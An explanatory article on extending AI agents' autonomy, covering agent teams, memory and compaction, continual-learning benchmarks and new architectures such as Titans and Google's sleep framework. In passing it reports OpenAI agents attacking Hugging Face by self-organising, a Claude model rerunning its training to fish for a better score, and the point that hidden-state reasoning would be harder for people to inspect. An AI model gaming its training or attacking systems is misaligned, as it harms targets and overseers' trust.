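On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts that the best of 100 would score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' measured advantage was somewhat larger than predicted. Putting all 100 agents into one team loses the benefit of keeping the best of several tries. On all four tasks where the researchers tested this, the team of 100 scored below both ten teams of ten and a single team of 64.

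They also compared adding agents with adding time on the classification task. Doubling one agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its mean score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, which is the same total agent time, gained 5.4 points. The single agent had nearly stopped improving, so a second approach helped more than extra time. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse, although a model trained to manage might do better than the 27-billion-weight model they used.

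These successes depend on a scorer that can distinguish better attempts from worse ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with less informative feedback along the way, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With the same number of model calls, a team with fixed roles finished only 1.5 percentage points ahead of a single agent, a difference well within chance. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that a team harness's completion rate on a set of long command-line tasks averaged 12.5 percentage points higher than that of baseline agents across three models. Completion rates alone don't show how much of that difference came from coordination and how much from extra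 computing.

### Copying from peers

Agents that can learn from each other also have to decide when to do so. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that each pursued their own reward. In the first experiment, each agent chose among 25 options with different average payoffs, like slot machines. Each round, it could look at a peer's latest choice and payoff before choosing. Looking and choosing both used tokens from the same allowance.

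A simple algorithm without a language model earned more when it could observe peers, so the information was useful. Three open language models of 14 to 20 billion weights gained no clear advantage from observing peers when token use was equal. They also earned 30% to 52% less per token, although only the largest drop was statistically significant. The options they copied were usually good. For the model with the largest drop, 93% of copied options were better than anything the agent had found itself. But once the agents saw a good option, they stopped looking for better ones, and some used so many tokens deciding whom to copy that they ran out before acting. Forcing them to explore or reserving tokens for the final choice did not give them an advantage over independent learners.

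In a second experiment, two other models wrote instructions for themselves, called skill files, and could copy and revise their peers' files. One found useful skills sooner and the other used a third fewer tokens on learning, but neither outperformed agents that learned alone at equal cost. By the end, most agents' skills descended from one or two of the group's first revisions.

Park and colleagues' agents avoided this problem partly because their instructions told them to try distinct approaches, to adopt a peer's method only when it was clearly better, and to keep a variation of their own. Training could perhaps teach a model to do this without instructions. That would make the agents more autonomous, since a person would no longer have to design the team's rules. There is some evidence that OpenAI's models can already organize themselves. In July 2026, while attacking the AI company Hugging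 Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

### Training on social games

Games with hidden roles can be used to train social skills and check the result automatically. In Werewolves, for example, most players try to identify a hidden minority by talking and voting, and the rules determine which side has won. He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on three such games in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained it to imitate winning players, then applied GRPO with the final win or loss as the main reward.

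The trained model won 81% of its games against a much larger model, up from 57% after imitation alone. On three games it had never practised, its win rate rose from 40% to 54%. The gain on new games is fragile. A repeat of the same training reached 51% on them early on, then fell to 38%, although ten runs of a lighter version all ended above the starting level. Trained agents shared information more openly, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated their votes, but training for too long made their messages formulaic.

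He and colleagues also compared self-play, in which one model controlled both sides, with training a single player beside frozen teammates and against a different model. Models improved equally fast with both methods at first, but over longer training the single-player method was more stable and transferred better to new games, possibly because the trained player couldn't rely on its partners and opponents adapting to its habits.

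The skills transferred only to other social games. In a tournament of 17 games, the improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, bargaining. These results don't show whether the skills help an agent manage staff or finish a software project. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better starting point for measuring that. Its benchmark scores a model's teamwork only on tasks the model can solve alone when it has all the information, so a failure is more likely to reflect poor collaboration than a lack of ability.

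### Is a faster team more autonomous?

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a team's speed with an exponent, $\lambda$, that economists use for human organizations. A team of $n$ agents finishes a job $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one agent, so with $\lambda = 1$, 100 agents would be 100 times as fast. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams.

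| Agents | Speed-up if $\lambda = 0.5$ | Speed-up if $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

A job that takes one agent 100 hours would therefore take 100 agents between 4 and 10 hours, or about 400 to 1,000 agent-hours in total. If the same range held for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team, a single agent would have needed between one and about six years. This is much less than a century because much of a large team's work is duplicated or spent on communication. But the exponent applies only if one agent would eventually finish, and an agent that has stopped improving would not.

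Teams of agents aren't always faster than a single agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams built better programs than solo agents but took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead agent waited for its workers.

Speed alone does not make an agent more autonomous in the sense used here. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an agent that finishes the same tasks in a tenth of the time has the same horizon. Many long jobs also can't be divided among agents. Each month of running a shop depends on the previous one, and Brown says experiments that have to run in sequence hold back research on AI models.

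A team is more autonomous than its members if it completes tasks they would fail, or needs a person less often. Separate agents can each keep a different part of a large project in context, which partly gets around the limits of a single context window. They can also check one another. For example, a second agent might have reminded Luna, the shop's manager, of its attendance policy. But repeated runs in METR's data suggest that copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the second agent might overlook the same things. The longest of the team experiments described here lasted four days and had a score to guide the agents throughout. A shop offers much less frequent feedback, and its agents would have to keep each other on course for a year.

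## Can an agent whose weights never change learn a job?

An agent with fixed weights can learn many of the facts and routines of a job by keeping them in its context or in outside files. In tests, this stored experience usually helps agents produce good work sooner, but it improves their final work less often. Agents also apply old lessons where they don't fit and overlook notes they need. The tests cover from a few hours to weeks of simulated work, while people often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become net productive, as Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

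### What six months of memory would take

For every token in its context, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each layer. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. This store, called the KV cache, saves the model from reprocessing the whole text each time it writes a token, but it takes up a lot of memory. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Each token needs

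$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. This is about 0.33 megabytes, so a million tokens need 328 gigabytes. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model at the same precision need only 140 gigabytes, and many users can share them, while each agent needs a cache for its own history. With ordinary attention, the model also has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. On hardware that reads five terabytes a second, this takes about 0.07 seconds per token.

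Each agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team used about 150,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, an agent would produce about 154 million tokens in 26 forty-hour weeks, and caching them would take 50 terabytes. Patel estimates that a video of the agent's screen would use a million tokens an hour, which would take about 340 terabytes to cache over the same period. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, in the news publication Transformer, several companies offer context windows of one to two million tokens. Even with the larger window, the agent would have to leave out almost 99% of the text record. A work diary of 5,000 tokens a day would fit, because it would total only 650,000 tokens. Much of the full record would be old test output that the agent could safely discard, but it has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need in later months.

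Text that fits in the context can still lower performance, as it did for the smaller models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without their earlier experience. Over 120 rounds of poker, Gemini 3 Flash earned 95 points when it kept its whole history and 197 when it started each round afresh. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 117 with its history and 158 without it, a gap that could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with its history. These figures combine the effects of the context's length and its content, since a model may also draw the wrong conclusions about its opponents from a few rounds.

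*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) calls the decline in a deployed agent's reliability as its memory and history build up "agent aging". Users may not notice the decline, because the agent can still answer fluently after losing an exact figure that the answer depends on.

### Compaction, notes, retrieval and fresh instances

The most common way to keep working past the limit is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize the work so far, replaces the older messages with the summary and continues. Claude Code and Codex both do this automatically. With a million-token window, the six-month record above would require about 150 compactions. If each one had an independent 99% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would survive them all only 22% of the time. A good summary keeps the details the agent uses often, so those most at risk are the ones it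 rarely uses, such as the terms of a contract that comes up for renewal once a year.

Some methods may work better than plain summarizing. *Context Language Models* (2026) tests another way of managing context on an open 27-billion-weight model, limited to 32,000 tokens and given no extra training. On one set of command-line tasks, the method matched Codex-style summarizing while using 70% as much computing. On another, it scored 73.7% and summarizing scored 67.0%.

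An agent can also write notes to a file, where they stay unchanged until it edits them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes that the model kept while working out unfamiliar games. Astra invented a shorthand for them, recording a sequence of moves in one puzzle as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test where it could run code, it also wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols.

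Skill files apply the same idea to recurring work. After finishing a task, the agent writes down instructions or code for that kind of task, and the harness loads the file when a similar task comes up. The agent then has to apply each skill to the right tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this with twelve rounds of code repair on several recurring families of tasks. With the stored skills held constant, a skill that helped its own family could improve or harm overall performance, depending only on which tasks could retrieve it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, found that successive improvements to an agent accumulated only when the process also guarded against breaking what already worked.

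Retrieval lets an agent keep many more notes than fit in its context. The harness typically divides the stored text into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the current request, then copies the passages with the most similar numbers into the context. But this search finds only passages that resemble the request. An agent drawing up next week's shifts might never search for an attendance policy, much as Luna failed to look up its own.

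The remaining substitute is for the main agent to brief a new copy of itself, which starts with an empty context, does part of the work and returns a short report. If the copy uses 200,000 tokens and reports back in 1,000, the main agent saves almost all of that space in its own context. The copy also starts without the earlier errors that made Sinha and colleagues' models less accurate. But anything it learned and left out of the report is lost when it finishes, unless it also saved a note.

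### How much the harness matters

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on these methods. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

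| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. More reasoning mostly helped in the Standard harness but made little difference in the Provider Adapter, possibly because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it. When both harnesses solved a game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The weights were the same throughout, so a developer who saw only the Standard score could easily mistake a limit of the harness for a limit of the model.

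The comparison does not show which of OpenAI's two features mattered more, because both changed together. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the gap is still more than 60 points. This suggests that keeping the conversation matters a great deal by itself. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to rely on these features. If so, the Standard harness put it at a disadvantage, and a model trained to write better notes might lose less under that harness.

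The scores also don't show that Astra could learn a job. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and people attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. The test measures how well the model keeps track of one game, but an employee has to carry lessons from one project to the next for months.

Harnesses also make a large difference in office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. It tested six models in two open harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With one chance to revise a failed submission, the models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, and every model did better in Hermes-Agent. *SCLATE* (2026), which tests ten models with several harnesses and memory systems, also finds that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and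 memory. It recommends evaluating the model, harness and memory system together.

### Do agents improve from one task to the next?

A high score on the fiftieth task doesn't show that an agent learned from the first forty-nine, because it might have done just as well without them. Asawa and colleagues deal with this by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They then calculate

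$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{exp}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{exp}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards in the two runs and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience, it has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement, so its gain is 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, each with a pattern that the agent can discover only through experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure table names and lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 earned 55% of the maximum reward with experience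 and 21% without it.

Across all six kinds of work, the gains were smaller:

| Way of keeping experience | Model | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| Mem0, automatic retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
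| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| ACE, a list of lessons updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support only the weaker claim that those systems had no clear advantage. Sonnet's lead over Claude Code could easily be due to chance, and Mem0 matched the full history for GPT-5.4. The longest sequence also has only 120 problems, which favours keeping everything, and an agent six months into a job could not do that.

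Agents sometimes fail because they misuse the experience they have kept. In a furniture sales forecasting task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales for five years. Its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, and it then predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product. It had let the latest result outweigh years of sales data. In another task, an agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of clinical studies. The fifteenth study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. The agent gave all 28 the same estimate, although earlier studies had covered some of those variables, and it scored almost nothing.

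*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory on sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed so that solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. These sequences distinguished better memory designs from worse ones much more clearly than ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee that earlier work will be useful. On ordinary sequences and on tasks set aside for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. A real job probably falls somewhere between the designed and ordinary sequences, because much of its work recurs but nobody arranges the tasks so that earlier solutions apply to later ones.

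More recent models also benefit unevenly. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout, and another started afresh on every problem. To measure speed, they averaged the best score so far, $r^{*}(t)$, over the time budget $B$:

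$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r^{*}(t)\,dt$$

An agent that reaches 80 points after 6 of its 30 minutes gets a $U$ of 64, while one that takes 15 minutes gets 40, although both finish with 80. Experience raised $U$ for all five agents, by 3 to 21 points. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly higher final score with experience, by 7.6 points. The final scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest agents without experience, fell by just under a point.

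The experienced agents were mainly quicker to produce a first valid solution, and some of those solutions were better. When Qin and colleagues measured time and score gains from that solution onward, experience no longer gave any agent an advantage. Similarly, a new employee who learns where the files are saves time but doesn't necessarily do better work. In some cases, the agents applied an earlier lesson too strongly or replaced a sound solution with one that fitted the practice data too closely. But each sequence had only three to five problems, and most comparisons come from a single pair of runs.

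*Continual Learning Exam* looks more like a job, with real working files and simulated office software. In one task, an engineer's assistant has five assignments: review possible updates to a processor design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. Even with feedback and a chance to revise, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

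These scores are weak evidence that agents fail to learn. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five only 24% of the time, whether or not it remembered anything. *Continual Learning Exam* did not compare these agents with ones that started afresh, though it acknowledges that this would be needed to isolate the value of knowledge carried between tasks. Marking may also have lowered the scores. To pass, a submission must meet all of the roughly 27 criteria for its assignment. The automatic marker agreed with people on 96.9% of criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would make at least one in more than half of its assessments. Some of those errors would have failed good work, but others would not have changed the result.

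### Must experience return to the weights?

Patel argues for updating weights partly because a company can't afford to keep enlarging a KV cache as its model learns from more and more users. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps people and models to generalize, whereas keeping an exact record of everything is more like being able to recite random tables of numbers. Deployment also shows what users need and which mistakes the model makes in real organizations. Patel estimates that inference, or running finished models, takes up 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing, and complains that almost none of it improves the model.

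Developers keep a model's weights frozen for practical reasons. Transformer explains that training a model on new material can overwrite what it already knows (catastrophic forgetting), and that updating it from user feedback would let malicious users corrupt it. Several research groups are working on models that update some of their weights during use.

Some people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved quickly. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said there was evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas went further, predicting that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In June 2026, Patel still described learning on the job as the next big breakthrough. The benchmarks from October and November tested leading agents with their weights frozen. If a solution requires lasting changes to a deployed model's weights, Douglas's prediction has not come true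 on this public evidence, although a company could have an unreleased method. "Satisfying" could also cover good notes and compaction. On that reading, Astra's near-perfect score partly supports his prediction, but the failures in longer sequences of work count against it.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel describes a more specific version of this argument, in which context windows grow until they can hold six months of work. At 0.33 megabytes a token, the 154 million tokens would need a cache of about 50 terabytes, which would be far too expensive today. Shrinking the cache a hundredfold would reduce that to about 500 gigabytes, but the model would still have to find and use what mattered in the record. *MetaClaw* (2026) offers one of the longer tests,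 with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays and rules that change in response to user feedback. Six months of a real job contains about 130 workdays, and each would involve far more than the benchmark's average of about 21 questions.

Scaling could also shorten the time an agent needs to learn a job. A model that already knows accounting well only has to learn the habits of one company. This may be why the strongest agents in Qin and colleagues' study gained so little from experience. But even a very capable agent has to learn on the job that one supplier always invoices late, or that the owner wants to approve every refund over $200. It can keep such facts in a short file, as long as it reads the file at the right moment.

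Developers can also use experience from many deployments to train the next model. For example, a developer could collect a million records of agents doing bookkeeping and train on the ones that went well. The weights of the model in use would not change, so an agent six months into its job would have to wait for the next release to benefit. This approach suits skills that many workplaces share. It is much less useful for knowledge that belongs to a single employer, since few records would contain it and the employer may forbid training on it.

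Judgement built up from many small experiences is the hardest part of the job to put in a file. A shop's buyer may learn what local customers like from thousands of sales, none of which seems worth a note. If an agent's weights could change, each sale could have a small effect on its judgement. An agent with fixed weights could keep all the sales records in a database and write a program to look for patterns, much as Astra wrote programs to predict patrols. This method works when the experience is recorded as data. It is less likely to work for sensing when a valued customer is about to leave, unless the signs are in what the customer has written.

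## Which changes to the model itself are proposed, and what have they shown?

Some researchers want models whose weights change during use, others want models that reason without writing text, and others want planners that search a learned simulation of the world. The published tests mostly use models far smaller than those behind the leading agents, and they measure prediction, recall or performance on short problems. So they are only weak evidence about whether any of these changes would let an agent work alone for longer.

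### Why new training erases old knowledge

To learn a job in its weights, a model has to store new facts without damaging old ones. Ordinary training does damage them, because each weight helps to store many facts. A miniature memory made of a single matrix $M$ shows how this happens. Each fact has a key $k$, a list of numbers of length 1 that represents the question, and a value $v$, the answer. The memory recalls the answer by computing $Mk$. The following update stores a new fact exactly:

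$$M' = M + (v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

The same update shifts the answer to any older question by $(v - Mk)$ times the overlap between that question's key and the new one. Suppose supplier A wants payment within 30 days and supplier B within 60, and the two questions are similar, so their keys have an overlap of 0.6. After an empty memory stores the first fact, it returns 30 for A and 18 for B. Storing the second fact raises B's answer by 42 to the correct 60, but also raises A's by 0.6 × 42, to about 55.

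Alternating between the two facts would eventually make both answers right. Pretraining works similarly, because developers mix their examples and keep correcting old answers along with new ones. An agent at work gets its experience in the order it happens, usually without the old examples, and this causes catastrophic forgetting. According to the publication Transformer, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it remains just as inevitable in large language models.

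IBM describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples, or regenerated versions of them, into the new training data. Regularization limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation. The third kind adds new weights for new skills. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a 2026 survey of such methods for language models found that they work in limited settings but do not yet allow smooth learning across tasks and over time.

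### Recurrent layers and hybrids

Recurrent layers address the cost of attention's growing store of keys and values. A simple recurrent alternative, linear attention, adds each key-value pair to one matrix and reads the matrix with a query $q$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t$$

The matrix is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so it becomes overloaded as key-value pairs accumulate. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes two common improvements. Mamba-2, a state-space model (a recurrent network whose hidden state follows a linear equation), uses a gate to fade the matrix's old contents. DeltaNet removes the old value for a key before writing the new one, as in the supplier example. A later version of DeltaNet combines both.

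Hybrid models keep some attention layers for exact recall and use recurrent layers elsewhere. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, an open model from 2025 with 48 billion weights, has three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention. At that ratio, the 50-terabyte cache needed for six months of an agent's work would shrink to about 12.5 terabytes. This reduces the memory that long contexts need, but it doesn't show that an agent would use them any better.

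### Titans, a memory that trains during use

Titans replaces the matrix with a small neural network that keeps training as the model reads. For each token, the network tries to predict the value from the key, and its error is $\ell = \lVert M(k) - v\rVert^2$. A large gradient of this error, written $g_t$, means that the pair was unexpected, so Behrouz and colleagues use it as a measure of surprise:

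$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the new token changes the memory. $\eta_t$ carries some of the surprise forward, so the memory also stores details that follow an unexpected event. $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting, from 0 (keep everything) to 1 (clear the memory). During pretraining, the model learns how to set all three for each token. Ordinary attention handles the recent text, while this memory supplies older information.

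Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans did better than recurrent models, and better than transformers with the same context window. It could also find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens. The other tests covered language modelling, common-sense questions, time series and DNA, but no agent tasks. The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights and trained on at most 30 billion tokens.

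*Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt and retested the model, and found that the memory recovers some of the information lost when a long text is split into chunks. However, updating the memory alone, with the rest of the model frozen, did not produce useful learning. Developers may therefore have to train the whole model around such a memory, which costs much more than attaching one to a finished model.

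TTT-E2E is another method that trains weights during use. NVIDIA reports results for models with three billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. The models' predictions kept improving with longer contexts, with no sign of a limit. The test measured prediction loss and speed, so it does not show whether the models could finish longer jobs.

Updating weights within one long text is also not enough for an agent to learn a job. For the agent to remember a customer a month later, a developer would have to save the updated weights and reload them, with a separate copy for each user or employer.

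### Hope, with memories that change at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformer as a memory system with only two speeds. Attention takes in every new token but loses it when the context ends, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, do not change after pretraining. The proposed architecture, Hope, adds a chain of feedforward blocks that update at speeds between these extremes. Block $\ell$ updates once every $C^{(\ell)}$ tokens, using the errors it has accumulated since its last update. In a diagram reproduced in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, the intervals range from 16 tokens to 16 million.

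If one block loses a fact during an update, a block that updates on a different schedule may still hold it, and training can pass it back to the first block. Hope also has a version of the Titans memory that learns to modify its own updates.

The language-modelling tests used models with up to 1.3 billion weights and up to 100 billion training tokens. Charts in The Decoder show an average benchmark score of about 58 for Hope, 57 for Titans and 52 for a transformer, so Titans had already achieved most of Hope's gain over the transformer. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's magazine that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

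Goodhart also objected that people trust current models partly because their weights stay the same. A company that tests an agent in January can expect the same weights in June. If the agent keeps learning, the company may have to test it again, and two customers could end up with agents that behave differently. More learning could therefore lead a cautious employer to allow less unsupervised work.

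### Google's sleep framework

On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way to move new knowledge from fast memories into slower ones. The method comes from Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*. While awake, the model takes in text as usual. Before a fast block is due for an update, the model stops taking input and goes through three steps:

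1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small network, called an expert, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, until the model with the fast block's new weights gives nearly the same outputs as the model did before the change.
3. It applies the new weights and clears any experts that earlier sleeps added to the fast block.

The slower block's existing weights stay frozen, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite them. An expert also takes little storage. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, two thin matrices with an inner width of 64 hold about 524,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix.

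In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has just read. It mixes in an unrelated expert at random to make the texts more varied. The system keeps the texts likely to change the model most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards a text if the copy trained on it then does better on a test. So dreaming needs somebody to supply a test, just as RL needs a checkable task. Such a test would be hard to write for a shop buyer's sense of what local customers want.

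In the most informative experiment, models had to answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see. SEAL, an earlier method, also trains a model on texts the model writes for itself.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
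| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, and the version with two memory levels is built on an ordinary transformer. Going from two levels to four added less than two points. The 200-passage test had 974 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the three-point lead over SEAL could be partly due to chance. These results are much stronger evidence for training on self-written texts than for a new architecture.

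A translation test gives better evidence about forgetting. Models learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that were absent from their pretraining. When an ordinary model learned both in sequence from its context, its performance fell almost to its starting level. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. On mathematics contests, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 to 2.8 points higher with the sleep method than with GRPO.

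Behrouz and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on a test of reasoning over texts of up to ten million tokens. But they first fine-tuned the model for that benchmark, and its performance dropped substantially without this step. An agent starting an unfamiliar job would have no comparable data to fine-tune on.

None of these experiments gave an agent a long task. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* adds that Google did not report how much computing a sleep cycle takes and that no outside group had replicated the results. The new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users. The article also warns that once the model has absorbed a false fact, correcting the source is no longer enough. Nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one fact from a model's weights without damaging others.

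Anthropic uses "dreaming" for something much simpler, in which a model revises its text notes between sessions. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test in the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so it fell off the same ledge three times. It compared its notes with a log of the session and corrected the entry, then crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single episode in a game, but it shows an agent getting further on its own without any change to its weights.

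### Reasoning in hidden states

Reasoning models think by writing text, and each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000, passes on at most 17 bits. The model chooses the token using its hidden state, a list of numbers that might hold about 131,000 bits (8,192 numbers of 16 bits each). Much of that may be useless, but a model could keep several possible next steps in a hidden state, while a written token commits it to one.

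Another reason to use hidden states is computational depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in one pass. Following a ball under a long series of shuffled cups, for example, can require more steps than one pass allows. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each new token gives the model another pass. A model that feeds its hidden state back into itself gets the extra passes without putting every step into words.

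In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta tested Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing out its steps, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic puzzle that required searching among alternatives, but worse on school mathematics. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-weight model that runs the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. More repetitions raised its scores on several reasoning benchmarks. Neither experiment tested agents on long tasks.

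OpenAI's harness feature for GPT-6 Astra preserves what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state" between requests. That state could be ordinary text that OpenAI conceals, so it isn't evidence that Astra reasons in hidden states. One reason for developers to keep a model's reasoning in text is that people can inspect it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, wrote that it was rerunning its training to fish for a better score. Hidden numbers would have been much harder to interpret.

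### JEPA and learned world models

Yann LeCun, who argues that the errors of text generators compound, has spent decades promoting a different design. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns what the system sees into an abstract summary, and a predictor $P$ estimates the summary of what comes next. In the version used for planning, the predictor also receives an action $a$. Training reduces the gap

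$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert$$

where $x$ is the present view and $y$ is the view after the action. A model that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to guess how each leaf will move. JEPA can leave the leaves out of the summary and keep the cars. Training also has to prevent an easy shortcut, because an encoder that gave every scene the same summary would make all the predictions correct and useless.

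To plan, the system gets a picture of the goal and compares possible sequences of actions. It picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal's summary, carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the search.

Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model with about 1.2 billion weights. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not part of its training, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing objects it had never seen before. This is a real improvement in what an agent can do unaided, but the tasks were short. For the longer ones, people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, which an agent running a shop would have to work out by itself.

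LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the combination of world model and planner beyond physical tasks. According to Transformer, the company wants a system that can simulate cause and effect abstractly and so break a goal, such as entering a new market, into smaller steps. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

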